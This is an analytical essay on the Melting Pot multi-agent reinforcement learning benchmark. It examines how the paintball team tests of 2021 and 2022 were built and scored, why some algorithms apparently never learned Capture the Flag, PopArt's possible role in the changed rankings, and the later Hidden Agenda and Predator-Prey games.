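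| *Capture the Flag* 2 | 1 focal agent, 3 A3C bots | 4 A3C bots | Flag pseudorewards |
| *Capture the Flag* 3 | 1 focal agent, 3 V-MPO bots | 4 V-MPO bots | Flag pseudorewards |
| *King of the Hill* 0 | 4 focal agents | 4 V-MPO bots | Ordinary reward |
| *King of the Hill* 1 | 4 focal agents | 4 A3C bots | Zap while in control |
| *King of the Hill* 2 | 4 focal agents | 4 V-MPO bots | Zap while in control |
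| *King of the Hill* 3 | 1 focal agent, 3 V-MPO bots | 4 V-MPO bots | Ordinary reward |
| *King of the Hill* 4 | 1 focal agent, 3 A3C bots | 4 A3C bots | Zap while in control |
| *King of the Hill* 5 | 1 focal agent, 3 V-MPO bots | 4 V-MPO bots | Zap while in control |

In half of the tests, the focal agents play with familiar teammates against unfamiliar opponents. Leibo and colleagues describe these as tests of learned teamwork. In the other half, which they describe as tests of ad hoc teamwork, one focal agent joins three bots against four more bots of the same kind.

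The strangers are less familiar in some tests than in others. In scenarios 0 and 3 of *King of the Hill*, the bots learned with V-MPO and the ordinary reward. One of the focal populations learned the same way, so for that population these tests may resemble the experiment in which Lanctot and colleagues paired agents from separate runs of the same training. The spawn-camping bots are probably less familiar, because they learned from a different reward.

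Each group of bots appears in one test of each type, but comparing the two returns doesn't by itself show whether the focal agents cooperate better with strangers than with each other. If four focal agents lose heavily to a team of bots and a lone focal agent loses only narrowly alongside the same bots, the reason may be that three competent bots can make up for one weak teammate, which four weak agents can't do for each other.

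Comparing each return with 0 is more useful. In the tests with a lone agent, replacing that agent with an eighth bot would make the two teams equally strong on average. The expected return would then be 0, because the game is zero-sum and gives both teams the same task. A lone agent whose average return is above 0 has therefore helped its team more than a typical bot would have, and one whose average is below 0 has helped less. When four focal agents play together, a return of 0 means that their team is about as strong as the bots' team.

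The lone agent's teammates and opponents also change at the same time, so a poor result could come from either change. No line-up gives an agent new teammates and familiar opponents.

Neither game has a resident scenario, in which focal agents outnumber bots. Such a scenario would be awkward to score in a game between two teams of four. Any line-up with five or more focal agents puts some on each side, so their rewards partly cancel out. If three focal agents and a bot beat four other focal agents, and each winner gets R points while each loser loses R, the focal per-capita return is (3R − 4R)/7 = −R/7, so the score would fall as the team with the bot did better.

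There is no universalization scenario either, since every policy would average 0.

None of the ten line-ups puts three focal agents and one bot against four other bots. Such a test would show how well a practiced group copes with a single newcomer. It would be visitor mode in Melting Pot, since the bots would outnumber the focal agents by five to three.

### Teams that changed every game

The agents in the tests with four focal agents had not trained as a fixed team. Leibo and colleagues trained eight agents together in each paintball game, and all eight played in every episode. At the start of each episode, every agent received one of the eight player places at random, so two agents could be teammates in one episode and opponents in the next.

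An agent plays with seven others, three of whom are its teammates. Any one of the seven is therefore on its side in 3/7 of games, or about 43 percent, and against it in the rest. There are 35 ways to choose three teammates from seven players, so the chance that an agent keeps the same three in the next game is 1 in 35.

The agents still got a lot of practice together. Each trained for a billion steps, or roughly a million games of 1,000 frames. Any four of the eight would therefore have played as a team about 29,000 times, though rarely twice in a row. Agapiou and colleagues kept assigning places at random in their 2022 experiments.

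This affects the kind of teamwork that the agents can learn. A habit that all eight agents share is much more useful than one that helps only with a particular teammate, which is useless whenever that teammate is on the other side. For instance, if every agent goes to the left entrance when it sees a teammate on the right, any four of them can cover both entrances. But because their opponents in training share this habit, the agents may also learn attacks that work only against players who defend this way.

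Reshuffling might help the agents play with strangers, because they have to adapt to a new combination of teammates in every game. Lanctot and colleagues found that training against a mixture of policies reduced the loss with unfamiliar players. But the eight paintball agents all learn together and may settle on the same customs, in which case reshuffling the teams gives them little practice with players who do things differently.

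Because of the reshuffling, these experiments also do not test teams whose members specialized in playing together. Such a team might play better than any four agents drawn from the group of eight, but its play might also decline more when one member leaves. Leibo and colleagues did not train fixed teams for comparison, so their results cannot show whether reshuffling made the agents better or worse at playing with strangers.

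## The first scores, July 2021

When Leibo and colleagues released Melting Pot in July 2021, they published returns for three learning algorithms in all 21 games. In *Capture the Flag*, every trained population did about as badly as agents that act at random. In *King of the Hill*, two of the algorithms did almost as badly, but teams trained with the third drew with one group of unfamiliar bots and easily beat another.

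### Three algorithms, one training run each

The researchers describe the first algorithm, A3C, as well-established and off-the-shelf. V-MPO was newer. Of the three, only OPRE was designed for games with several learning agents. An OPRE agent has 16 component policies and learns when to use each. During training, the part of OPRE that estimates how well the agent is doing also receives the other players' views, which are not available in the test.

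All three algorithms used image-processing and memory networks of the same size. Leibo and colleagues took the other settings from the original publications and did not tune them for Melting Pot. They ran each algorithm once on each game, so it produced a single group of eight agents for each paintball game.

With only one run, nobody can tell how much of a score came from the algorithm rather than luck. Another random starting point might have led the same algorithm to a different style of play. The table of returns also has no margins of error, so small differences in it mean little.

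### Capture the Flag: no better than random

These are the average returns in the four *Capture the Flag* tests:

| Test | A3C | OPRE | V-MPO | Prosocial A3C | Exploiter | Random agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 focal agents against 4 A3C bots | −12.8 | −12.8 | −12.3 | −12.8 | −1.8 | −12.9 |
| 4 focal agents against 4 V-MPO bots | −14.4 | −14.3 | −14.6 | −14.1 | −2.6 | −14.2 |
| 1 focal agent among A3C bots | −3.8 | −3.7 | −4.1 | −3.7 | 5.7 | −3.8 |
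| 1 focal agent among V-MPO bots | −3.8 | −3.6 | −4.2 | −3.6 | 5.5 | −3.6 |

If each capture is worth one point, as stated in *Paintball*, a return of −12.8 means the bots made about 13 more captures per game than the focal team. In all four tests, the returns for A3C, OPRE and V-MPO were within 0.6 of a capture of the random agent's. V-MPO did slightly worse than the random agent in three of the four.

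Leibo and colleagues write only that the agents score far below the exploiters in this game. They do not say whether the agents learned teamwork that fails with strangers or never learned to capture a flag, in which case the tests had no teamwork to measure.

### Why self-play scores can't settle it

In most games, a researcher could use the self-play score to decide between these explanations. A high score in self-play and a low one in the test would suggest that the agents had learned the game but failed with unfamiliar players, while low scores in both would suggest that they had never learned it.

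The cooking games in the same release show how useful this check can be. In *Collaborative Cooking: Impassable*, a counter divides the kitchen and no player can make a dish alone. All the algorithms scored 0.0 in self-play, so Leibo and colleagues could conclude that none had been able to learn the game. A single A3C agent placed with three competent bots scored 211.7, but the random agent scored 198.6, which shows that the bots' cooking accounted for most of the score.

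The self-play scores for *Capture the Flag* are also 0.0, but here they are uninformative, because the two teams' returns cancel out whether the players are experts or beginners. A single agent could average above 0 by playing better than the other seven, but that would show only that it was the best of its group.

Another way to find out would be to count the captures in self-play or play the trained team against four random agents. Jaderberg and colleagues had faced the same problem in their 3D version of the game. They tracked their agents' progress with Elo ratings, which come from chess and estimate a player's strength from wins and losses, and included scripted bots, people and a random agent in the comparison. Leibo and colleagues also calculated Elo ratings, but only for the competitive games as a group, so the ratings do not show what the agents could do in *Capture the Flag*.

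### Signs that the agents never learned to capture

Self-play can't show which explanation is right, but the test scores favor the second. This is an inference from the published numbers, and Leibo and colleagues do not draw it.

The focal agents had familiar teammates in the first two tests, so trouble with unfamiliar teammates can't explain those results. Unfamiliar opponents could explain them only if the agents had learned to play well together, then lost the whole benefit of a billion steps of practice when their opponents changed. But agents that had learned to shoot, defend and carry flags would probably keep some advantage over random players, even if their tactics suited different opponents.

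One objection is that the bots may be so strong that they beat any weak team by about 13 captures, so a team with some skill would score no better than a team with none. But this can't easily explain the tests with one focal agent, where three capable teammates keep the game much closer. The exploiter's returns of more than 5 show that a single player can make a large difference in these tests, yet the trained agents contributed no more than a random agent.

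Some of the bots also learned with A3C, but they received pseudorewards for steps towards a capture, such as picking up the flag. Four of these bots beat four A3C agents trained on the ordinary reward by 12.8 captures a game, so the algorithm could learn to play this game well when it had intermediate rewards. However, the researchers also checked the bots' behavior and rejected candidates that failed, which they did not do with the focal agents, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment.

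Jaderberg and colleagues found something similar in their own game. Their baseline agent learned nothing when its only reward was for winning. It improved a great deal with hand-tuned rewards for intermediate events, but did not reach the level of strong human players. Their best agents, which developed their own internal rewards during training, played well above that level. The ordinary reward in Melting Pot is somewhat more helpful than a reward for winning, since it arrives at each capture instead of at the end of the game, but it does not help agents that never make a capture.

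### Agents with nothing to learn from

The column for prosocial A3C gives the most direct evidence. Leibo and colleagues trained "prosocial" variants of their algorithms, in which each agent receives the average reward of all the players instead of its own. An agent then gains nothing by taking apples from the others, so it has a reason to cooperate.

In a game between two teams, this removes the reward. Members of a team already receive the same amount, so sharing among all the players only averages in the opponents' rewards. When red makes a capture, every player's share is (4 − 4)/8 = 0. The shares are also 0 on every frame of *King of the Hill*. A prosocial agent therefore receives 0 whatever it does. A3C gives agents a small bonus for keeping their actions unpredictable, which would tend to push such an agent towards random play.

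It isn't clear where the numbers in this column came from. In a figure caption, the researchers write that they did not train prosocial variants on zero-sum games, because the average return is zero by definition. Their table of raw returns accordingly has no paintball entries for prosocial OPRE or prosocial V-MPO, but it has them for prosocial A3C, and the paper does not explain why. If the label is right, these agents either trained without useful reward or did not train at all.

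The agents that had no reward to learn from make a good comparison group in both cases. In *Capture the Flag*, they scored −12.8, −14.1, −3.7 and −3.6. The ordinary A3C agents, which could earn points for captures, scored −12.8, −14.4, −3.8 and −3.8. After a billion steps with the real reward, they were apparently no better than the agents without one.

The *Capture the Flag* tests of 2021 therefore probably measured very little teamwork, whether with strangers or familiar partners. For the same reason, the prosocial scores in the paintball games should not count towards the paper's broader finding that agents trained to maximize the collective reward often cope worse with strangers. The agents may still have learned something. They may have made a few captures against each other, or learned to paint corridors in ways that didn't help against much stronger players.

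### What the exploiters' lead includes

The exploiters did far better than the trained agents. Four of them lost to the A3C bots by only 1.8 captures, about 11 captures better than the A3C focal team. This gap might be due to the focal team not having met the bots before, since the exploiters also used A3C and trained for up to the same number of steps.

But the exploiters also had a second advantage, which was that they practiced with bots that already knew how to capture flags, so their rewards changed with their behavior from the beginning. If a beginner stops one flag carrier with a lucky shot, its team loses by 12 instead of 13, and the learning algorithm can reinforce the shot. Learning is even easier for an exploiter that starts on a team with three bots, because its teammates capture flags and it can learn which of its actions help them. In self-play among beginners, the same lucky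 shot earns no reward, because nobody was about to score.

The gap of 11 captures therefore combines the benefit of knowing these particular bots with the benefit of a more informative reward. To separate these two benefits, a researcher could train agents in self-play with the bots' pseudorewards until they captured flags reliably, then test them with unfamiliar players. The remaining gap between those agents and the exploiters would better estimate how much unfamiliarity reduces performance.

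The exploiters' scores are also hard to interpret as upper bounds, because the exploiters lost on average, with a return of −1.8, and a better team could presumably score higher. That return could mean that they made no captures but defended very well, or that they made ten and conceded nearly twelve. With bots as teammates, the exploiter earned about 5.6. An eighth bot in its place would average 0, so the exploiter was considerably more useful to its team than a typical bot. Some of that advantage may have come from learning the opponents' weaknesses, which no agent could be expected to know in advance.

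### King of the Hill: one algorithm pulls ahead

The *King of the Hill* results are much more varied:

| Test | A3C | OPRE | V-MPO | Prosocial A3C | Exploiter | Random agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 focal agents against default V-MPO bots | −969.5 | −978.2 | −3.2 | −990.4 | −990.4 | −990.4 |
| 4 focal agents against A3C zap bots | −895.0 | −942.4 | 627.8 | −990.0 | −991.1 | −990.6 |
| 4 focal agents against V-MPO zap bots | −976.5 | −987.6 | −155.9 | −990.4 | −990.6 | −990.6 |
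| 1 focal agent among default V-MPO bots | −535.4 | −547.7 | −55.4 | −600.9 | −607.9 | −603.8 |
| 1 focal agent among A3C zap bots | −44.6 | −12.2 | 402.4 | −84.5 | −105.6 | −144.8 |
| 1 focal agent among V-MPO zap bots | −598.7 | −630.7 | −38.9 | −707.8 | −661.4 | −652.5 |

Here "default" bots trained with the game's ordinary reward, and "zap" bots trained with the reward for zapping opponents while in control of the hill. The V-MPO zap bots are the ones that wait at the rival's base.

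Four V-MPO agents were almost exactly as strong as the default V-MPO bots. They beat the A3C zap bots by 627.8 points. If one team or the other held the hill on every frame, the agents held it for about 814 of 1,000 frames and the bots for 186. The agents lost to the bots that camp at the base, but not badly. On the same assumption, they held the hill for about 422 frames and the bots for 578.

These agents had clearly learned the game, and much of what they learned worked against opponents they had never met. The A3C bots are an especially good test of this because they were trained with a different algorithm and a different reward. The V-MPO agents lost to the campers, though. The researchers expected a focal team to beat the campers by running straight for the hill, and the V-MPO agents evidently did not do this well enough to win.

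A3C and OPRE teams lost nearly every frame. They did slightly better than the random agent, by up to 96 points, so they may have learned something. As in *Capture the Flag*, the self-play average is always 0, so it can't be used to measure how much they learned.

The rescaled scores hide some of this. Against the campers, the best return of any agent was V-MPO's −155.9 and the worst was −990.6. V-MPO's performance score is therefore

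(−155.9 + 990.6)/(−155.9 + 990.6) = 1

and A3C's is

(−976.5 + 990.6)/(−155.9 + 990.6) = 14.1/834.7 ≈ 0.02

V-MPO gets a perfect score of 1 for a match that it lost, so a reader who saw only the score might think that its agents had solved spawn camping.

### A technical reason for V-MPO's lead

V-MPO's advantage may come from PopArt rather than better teamwork. PopArt keeps learning updates at a manageable size when rewards grow or shrink during training, and V-MPO was the only one of the three algorithms to use it. Agapiou and colleagues later suggested that PopArt was the most likely reason for V-MPO's overall lead in the 2021 results. Their explanation was not specific to *King of the Hill*, but it fits that game well.

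The algorithms discount future rewards by 1 percent per frame. A team that expects to hold the hill indefinitely, earning 1 point on each frame, therefore expects a discounted total of

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100

In the other game, a capture is worth 1 when it happens. An algorithm tuned for totals of around 1 may make adjustments that are much too large when totals approach 100, but PopArt protects against this.

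The exploiters' failure also suggests this. Leibo and colleagues attribute it to the bots' strength, since an exploiter that always loses learns little. That makes sense when four exploiters face four bots, but a lone exploiter has three strong teammates and plays in a fairly close match. Under those conditions, exploiters learned very well in *Capture the Flag* but ended up close to the random agent in *King of the Hill*. The exploiters used A3C without PopArt.

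The A3C zap bots, which earned a point per zap, learned to play effectively. Their reward probably added up to far less than a point per frame. None of this proves that PopArt was responsible, but it means that a low score for A3C or OPRE in this game can't be taken as evidence of poor teamwork.

### One agent among seven bots

In the tests with a single focal agent, the natural point of comparison is 0, the average that an eighth bot would earn in the agent's place. The random agent shows how much a team suffers when it has, in effect, a useless fourth player. One can then work out how much of that damage a trained agent avoids:

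share = (R − R_random)/(0 − R_random)

A random agent scores 0 percent on this scale and an agent as useful as a bot scores 100 percent. Melting Pot does not use this measure, but it is easy to calculate from the published returns and does not depend on how well an exploiter learned.

Among the default V-MPO bots, the random agent's return was −603.8. A useless teammate was therefore very costly. An A3C agent scored −535.4, so its share is (−535.4 + 603.8)/603.8, or about 11 percent. The V-MPO agent scored −55.4, a share of about 91 percent. The results for all three groups of bots are:

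| Seven other players | A3C | OPRE | V-MPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default V-MPO bots | 11% | 9% | 91% |
| A3C zap bots | 69% | 92% | 378% |
| V-MPO zap bots | 8% | 3% | 94% |

On this measure, the V-MPO agent was nearly as useful as a bot to both groups of V-MPO bots, and far more useful than one to the A3C bots. With three A3C zap bots as teammates, it turned an otherwise even match into a lead of 402.4 points.

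That result shows an agent can help teammates it has never met, but not necessarily that it coordinates with them. A player that shoots accurately and keeps repainting the hill would help almost any team. Carroll and colleagues raised the same doubt about the agents in 3D *Capture the Flag*, and the returns here don't resolve it either.

The figures of 69 and 92 percent for A3C and OPRE need more caution. With a random agent, the A3C zap bots lose only 144.8 points, so small differences in return become large percentages. Prosocial A3C, which had no useful reward to learn from, scored −84.5 with the same bots, or 42 percent. Its network may have settled into habits, such as firing more often, that happened to be useful. Some of the ordinary A3C agent's score could have arisen the same way.

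OPRE's results also show how widely the two types of test can differ. One OPRE agent among A3C zap bots scored −12.2, almost as well as a bot. Four OPRE agents lost to the same bots by 942.4. If players contributed independently, four agents would lose by about four times as much as one, or roughly 49 points. Instead, the four could hardly ever hold the hill. An agent may be a decent helper on a team that already knows how to take the hill, but be unable to take it with three others like itself.

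### Do unfamiliar teammates cost V-MPO anything?

Only V-MPO's agents played this game well, so their scores are the best evidence here of whether unfamiliar teammates are a handicap. As a rough guide, if players contribute independently, replacing one bot with a V-MPO agent should change the result by a quarter as much as replacing all four.

| Bots | A quarter of the four-agent return | Actual return of one agent |
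|---|---|---|
| Default V-MPO bots | −0.8 | −55.4 |
| A3C zap bots | 157.0 | 402.4 |
| V-MPO zap bots | −39.0 | −38.9 |

The lone agent scored below this estimate with the default bots, matched it exactly with the V-MPO zap bots, and scored much higher with the A3C zap bots. Only the first result is what one would expect if the agent struggled to work with unfamiliar teammates, so playing with them did not consistently lower its score.

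I would not put much weight on the individual figures, since OPRE's scores show that the assumption can be badly wrong. The two tests also differ in how familiar the opponents are with the other team. When four V-MPO agents play four default bots, both teams face unfamiliar opponents, but when one agent joins three of the bots, the opposing bots face mostly players of their own kind. This might give the opposing bots an advantage, which could account for some of the 55 points.

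### Strangers from the same algorithm

Another weakness of the comparison between algorithms is that the default V-MPO bots learned with the same algorithm and reward as the V-MPO focal agents. They had never met, but they may have learned similar habits, such as how many players stay on the hill and which entrance they guard. The A3C and OPRE agents had no similarly trained bots to play with, because no bots learned with A3C and the ordinary reward, and none learned with OPRE at all.

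This matters most for the 91 percent result among default bots. It could mean that the agent adapts well to unfamiliar players, or that the bots play much like the agents it trained with. The even result between four V-MPO agents and four default bots would also be expected if the two training runs had led to similar ways of playing.

Agents trained with the same algorithm don't necessarily play well together. In the laser tag experiments by Lanctot and colleagues, players from separate runs of the same algorithm did much worse together than players that had trained together. Similarity also can't explain all of V-MPO's results, because its agents did best with and against the A3C zap bots, the group least like them.

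A fairer comparison would include bots from every algorithm, so that each focal population met the same mixture of related and unrelated bots. Researchers could then report the scores with related bots separately. In the 2021 results, the two tests with A3C zap bots come closest to testing agents with unrelated bots. These bots were also the weakest of the three groups against V-MPO, so a high score against them may reflect their weakness as much as the agents' flexibility.

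### Games where the loss is visible

Some games without teams give much clearer evidence of failure with strangers, because their self-play scores show what the agents had learned beforehand. In *Stag Hunt in the Matrix*, players collect resources that stand for stag or hare. When two players meet, each earns 4 points if both chose stag. A player who chose stag earns nothing if the other chose hare, and a player who chose hare always earns 2.

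Prosocial OPRE averaged a return of 41.6 at this in self-play, against 29.5 for ordinary OPRE. Leibo and colleagues then placed one agent among seven bots that mostly play hare, where the best response is to play hare too. The prosocial agent scored 2.4, close to the random agent's 1.3, while the ordinary OPRE agent scored 26.4. The researchers attribute the prosocial agent's low score to training in which everybody else cooperated, so that it learned only to cooperate.

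That can't be the full explanation, because the prosocial agent did worse even among seven unfamiliar bots that mostly play stag, where cooperation is the right choice. It scored 16.4 and the ordinary agent scored 34.1. It may also have come to rely on its training partners' habits in finding each other or sharing out the stag resources, though the scores alone can't confirm this.

In *Chemistry: Metabolic Cycles*, the OPRE agents instead failed almost completely with copies of themselves, but kept 58 to 75 percent of their self-play return with strangers. In the test where a single bot joined a group of OPRE agents, they even outscored the exploiter, 177.6 to 153.8.

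Paintball could have a similar weakness, because four copies of an agent that always defends would never score. Playing four copies of one agent against four bots would give a meaningful return, but the 2021 tests did not include that line-up.

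## The 2022 revision and its other team games

In 2022, Agapiou and colleagues more than doubled the number of games in Melting Pot, to over 50, and more than tripled the number of tests, to over 250. They cut the paintball tests from ten to six, but added two other kinds of game with opposing sides, *Hidden Agenda* and *Predator-Prey*. When they compared the three learning algorithms again, the one that had ranked last in 2021 ranked first.

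### Players with different roles

The first release fully supported only symmetric games, in which every player has the same actions and the same kind of view. The revised version lets a game assign its players different roles. In *Predator-Prey*, for instance, predators hunt while prey look for food, and predators run faster but tire sooner.

Each agent keeps one role throughout training, and researchers take this into account when they fill the places in a test. If place i has the role rᵢ, they draw its player as follows:

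focal agent: πᵢ ~ f(· | rᵢ)

bot: πᵢ ~ g(· | rᵢ)

The sign ~ means "drawn at random from", f is the focal population and g is the background population. The condition after the bar restricts the draw to players for that role, so an agent that has only played prey is never drawn as a predator.

This makes training specialists safer if the game's rules define their roles. Paintball's rules don't, so a random draw can still leave a team without a defender.

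The researchers still drew focal agents with replacement in the tests, so an agent could be teamed with a copy of itself. Copies are more common when a role has few agents. If a population has four agents trained as crewmates for *Hidden Agenda*, and a test needs four crewmates, the chance of drawing at least one pair of copies is 1 − (4 × 3 × 2 × 1)/4⁴, or about 91 percent. The chance is 59 percent for paintball teams drawn from a group of eight.

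The researchers also ran each algorithm three times on each game instead of once. Three runs give some idea of how much luck matters, but only a rough estimate of the average. If three runs had returns of −100, −400 and −900, for example, the mean would be −467, with a standard error of about 233.

### Six paintball line-ups

The new paintball tests keep the two basic arrangements from 2021:

| Game and scenario | Side with focal agents | Opposing side | How the bots trained |
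|---|---|---|---|
| *Capture the Flag* 0 | 4 focal agents | 4 bots | Flag pseudorewards |
| *Capture the Flag* 1 | 1 focal agent, 3 bots | 4 bots | Flag pseudorewards |
| *King of the Hill* 0 | 4 focal agents | 4 bots | Ordinary reward |
| *King of the Hill* 1 | 4 focal agents | 4 bots | Zap while in control |
| *King of the Hill* 2 | 1 focal agent, 3 bots | 4 bots | Ordinary reward |
| *King of the Hill* 3 | 1 focal agent, 3 bots | 4 bots | Zap while in control |

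The scenario numbering changed in 2022, so the same number can refer to different scenarios in the two sets of results. Scenario 3 of *King of the Hill* placed a lone agent among bots trained with the ordinary reward in 2021, but among bots that camp at the rival's base in 2022.

The older tests came in separate versions for A3C bots and V-MPO bots. Agapiou and colleagues describe the new paintball bots without naming the algorithm that trained them, so it is harder to tell how closely the bots resemble each focal population.

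### Capture the Flag stays at the random level

Agapiou and colleagues list *Capture the Flag* among the games in which their agents "failed to generalize at all" and scored very close to random, so the poor result of 2021 was not just one unlucky training run. The list also includes the cooking games and *Running with Scissors*, a game based on rock-paper-scissors.

The agents' scores could mean that they had learned to play but could not cope with unfamiliar players, as "failed to generalize" suggests, or that they had never learned to capture a flag. The second explanation was more likely in 2021. It would be less likely in 2022 if the focal agents had trained with the bots' pseudorewards.

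The focal agents probably trained without these extra rewards for intermediate events. Agapiou and colleagues say they used the rewards to train the bots, but don't mention them in their account of how they trained the focal agents. The focal agents of 2021 had learned without them.

The 2022 report plots test scores against training time, which the first paper did not do. The researchers saved copies of the agents at intervals during training and ran each copy through the tests. Scores should rise and then fall if agents first learn to play and later come to depend on each other's habits, and should stay near the random agent's if they never learn to play. In paintball, these curves are much more informative than the training curve, which always stays at 0. However, Agapiou and colleagues do not discuss the paintball curves in their text and give only the general verdict.

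The scoring method, at least, does not explain the low scores. *Capture the Flag* is not on the researchers' list of tests in which the exploiter did no better than the random agent, so an agent that practiced with the bots could learn something useful in both tests.

### King of the Hill without a reliable upper bound

In *King of the Hill*, the exploiters did no better than the random agent in scenarios 0, 1 and 3. Three of the game's four test scenarios therefore have no useful upper bound, and the best focal population in each scores 1 even if it lost badly to the bots.

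This has a large effect on the game's overall score, which is the average over its scenarios. Suppose one population has the highest return in all three faulty tests and gets a score of s in scenario 2. Its average is then

(1 + 1 + 1 + s)/4

which is at least 0.75, even if s is 0. A population could reach that figure by beating the bots in three tests, or by losing to them less heavily than the other populations did. If no population did much better than random in one of these tests, the rescaling would also stretch small, accidental differences over the whole range from 0 to 1.

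The researchers had the same problem in the two-player version of *Running with Scissors*, where an ACB exploiter did no better than random in five tests. They replaced it with an OPRE exploiter, which achieved strong results, but they report no replacement for *King of the Hill*. One option would be to start the exploiter from agents that had already learned the game in self-play, so that it would not face strong bots untrained.

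The raw returns avoid this problem. On the project's software page, Leibo and colleagues link to a notebook with the evaluation results from the 2022 report.

### Why the ranking reversed

In 2021, V-MPO had the highest average score, followed by OPRE and A3C. In 2022, the researchers' version of A3C, renamed ACB, moved to first place, followed by V-MPO and OPRE. Agapiou and colleagues think this is mainly because they had since added PopArt, a layer that normalizes rewards, to ACB and OPRE.

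During training, the algorithms compare the reward that an agent collects with a prediction of how much it would collect. If the agent does better than predicted, the algorithm makes its recent actions more likely. PopArt keeps a running estimate of how widely returns vary, σ, and uses it to rescale the difference:

normalized difference = (G − V)/σ

Here G is the return and V is the prediction. If a *King of the Hill* agent gets a return of 60 when the prediction was 40, and σ is 20, the normalized difference is 1. In a game with smaller rewards, if the return is 1, the prediction was 0.5, and σ is 0.5, the normalized difference is also 1. The same learning settings can then work for both games.

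This calculation has nothing to do with other players and would be just as useful to an agent playing alone. Yet if the researchers are right, it helped ACB's ranking more than OPRE's special design for games with several learners helped OPRE's. A higher average score in Melting Pot is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm produces more cooperative agents. The algorithm may just produce agents that have learned the games better, and a more skilled player will often score higher with any teammates.

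PopArt can't help when there is no reward to rescale. If nobody ever captures a flag, the difference between return and prediction stays at 0 whatever σ is. This may be why ACB and OPRE still did poorly in *Capture the Flag* after PopArt was added.

The explanation is still a hypothesis. The best check would be to compare ACB's scores when trained with and without PopArt on the same games, but Agapiou and colleagues report no such experiment. One advantage of the new comparison is that ACB and V-MPO now differ only in their loss, the formula that determines how an agent learns from its experience.

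The evidence from *King of the Hill* is mixed. The lone exploiters of 2021, which lacked PopArt, did about as badly as a random agent among V-MPO bots. The 2022 exploiters learned with ACB or OPRE, both of which had PopArt by then. The lone exploiter among default bots is not on the 2022 list of failures, which fits the researchers' explanation. But the lone exploiter among spawn campers still did no better than a random agent, so the size of the rewards can't have been its only difficulty. When opponents zap players as soon as they appear, an untrained agent may spend too little time in play to learn much.

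The mix of games may also have contributed to the reversal. In 2021 the three algorithms performed about equally well in games that combine cooperation and competition, and V-MPO did best in competitive games such as *King of the Hill*. Paintball's share of the tests fell from 12 percent (ten of about 85) in 2021 to 2 percent (six of about 256) in 2022, so success in paintball counted for much less. Leibo and colleagues had warned in the first paper that any ranking depends on how much each test counts.

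Agapiou and colleagues also moved to different computer hardware and had to adjust the algorithms' settings again. They did this on a limited set of games, using the total return of a population playing with itself and the returns of exploiters rather than the test scores. In paintball, a population's total return is always 0, so that measure could not have helped to find good settings for the game.

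The researchers offer several possible reasons for OPRE's fall to last place. PopArt may have helped it less than it helped ACB, the new tests may have been harder for it, or the change of hardware may have affected it differently. They also point to a change in how OPRE received the other players' processed views during training. In 2021 it received them side by side, but in 2022 it received their average, which probably works less well in games with many players. In paintball, this average would combine the views of three teammates with those of four opponents, even though the same event can be good for one side and bad for the other.

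The researchers present the scores as a rough guide to what standard methods can achieve. They ask readers not to treat the ranking of the algorithms as definitive, since they did not tune each one carefully.

### Hidden Agenda: a team with a hidden opponent

In paintball, players can recognize their teammates by color. In *Hidden Agenda*, four crewmates work alongside one impostor, and only the impostor knows everyone's role.

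The crewmates collect gems, carrying up to two at a time, and drop them at a deposit in the middle of the map. The impostor has a beam that freezes a crewmate for the rest of the game. Every 200 steps, or sooner if the impostor fires within view of another player, the game moves everyone to a room for a vote. The vote lasts 25 steps, and players can see each other's choices and change their own until the end. A player who then has a simple majority of the votes leaves the game.

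The game can end in four ways:

- The crewmates win if they deposit 32 gems.
- The crewmates win if they vote out the impostor.
- The impostor wins if only one active crewmate remains.
- If none of these things happens within 3,000 steps, the game is a tie and everyone gets 0.

The crewmates can win the first way without identifying the impostor. At two gems per trip, they need 16 trips, or four each. But a crewmate working alone is an easier target, and each loss makes the next vote harder.

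If a majority means more than half of the players still able to vote, the crewmates at first need three of the five votes to remove the impostor, so one of the four can vote wrongly. After the impostor freezes one crewmate, the remaining three must all vote against the impostor. If two crewmates are left, the impostor needs to mislead just one, because the two of them could then vote out the other crewmate and end the game.

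The revised suite has three tests for this game:

| Scenario | Focal agents | Bots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 crewmates | 1 impostor that hunts crewmates |
| 1 | 1 impostor | 4 crewmates that collect gems |
| 2 | 2 crewmates | 2 crewmates that collect gems, 1 impostor that hunts |

In Scenario 2, two familiar agents share a team with two strangers, an arrangement that paintball lacks. A focal crewmate that learned to suspect anyone who behaves unlike its training partners might vote against the honest bots on its own side. A paintball agent may coordinate badly with an unfamiliar teammate, but it has no reason to mistake that teammate for an opponent.

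The bots play less well than the rules allow, which makes these tests easier. The impostor in scenario 0 freezes crewmates at the first opportunity and takes little care to avoid being seen, so the focal crewmates have less need to work out who the impostor is. The crewmates in scenario 1 run away when the impostor chases them, but they are not particularly good at identifying the impostor or voting. A high score in these tests would not show that an agent could expose a careful impostor or fool an attentive crew.

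The game is zero-sum between teams, but the average return of all five players is not always 0 because the teams have different sizes. If a win is worth 1 point to each winner and a loss costs each loser 1 point, a crewmate victory gives an average of (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6, and an impostor victory gives −0.6. The self-play score therefore shows which side tends to win but not how well either side plays, since the crewmates could win often through good teamwork or because the impostor plays badly.

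The same arithmetic would be a problem for prosocial training, in which every player receives the average reward. An impostor trained this way would earn 0.6 when the crewmates won and lose 0.6 when it won, so it would have an incentive to get caught.

### Predator-Prey: sides without a shared reward

Paintball players can't hurt their teammates, but in *Predator-Prey* a predator can eat another predator. It gets no reward for this, although it may benefit from removing a competitor for prey. The prey can't eat each other.

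The prey earn 1 point for an apple and 18 for an acorn. An acorn takes a long time to eat, and the prey can't move until it has finished. Prey can escape into tall grass, which predators can't enter, though a predator can still reach prey at the edge. Both predators and prey return 200 steps after another player eats them.

Prey can also protect each other by staying close together. When a predator attacks, the game counts the other prey within a radius of 3, leaving out any that are busy with an acorn. If these outnumber the predators in the area, the attack fails. Two such companions can therefore protect a prey from one predator but not from two.

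This rule gives each side a reason to cooperate, but the rewards give its members an incentive not to. A prey is safer in the group but more likely to reach food first if it leaves. A predator that eats another predator has less competition, but it also loses a partner that could help it break up a group of prey. In the *Alley Hunt* map, the predators can trap the prey behind a narrow passage near their starting area. Agapiou and colleagues note that predators there need to resist eating each other, because more prey will escape if fewer predators guard the passage.

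The game has four maps and 22 tests. Each map has a test in which focal agents play all the prey against bot predators, and another in which they play all the predators against bot prey. Each also has two tests in which a single focal agent joins a group of bots, as a predator in one and as prey in the other. That agent has never met any of its teammates or opponents.

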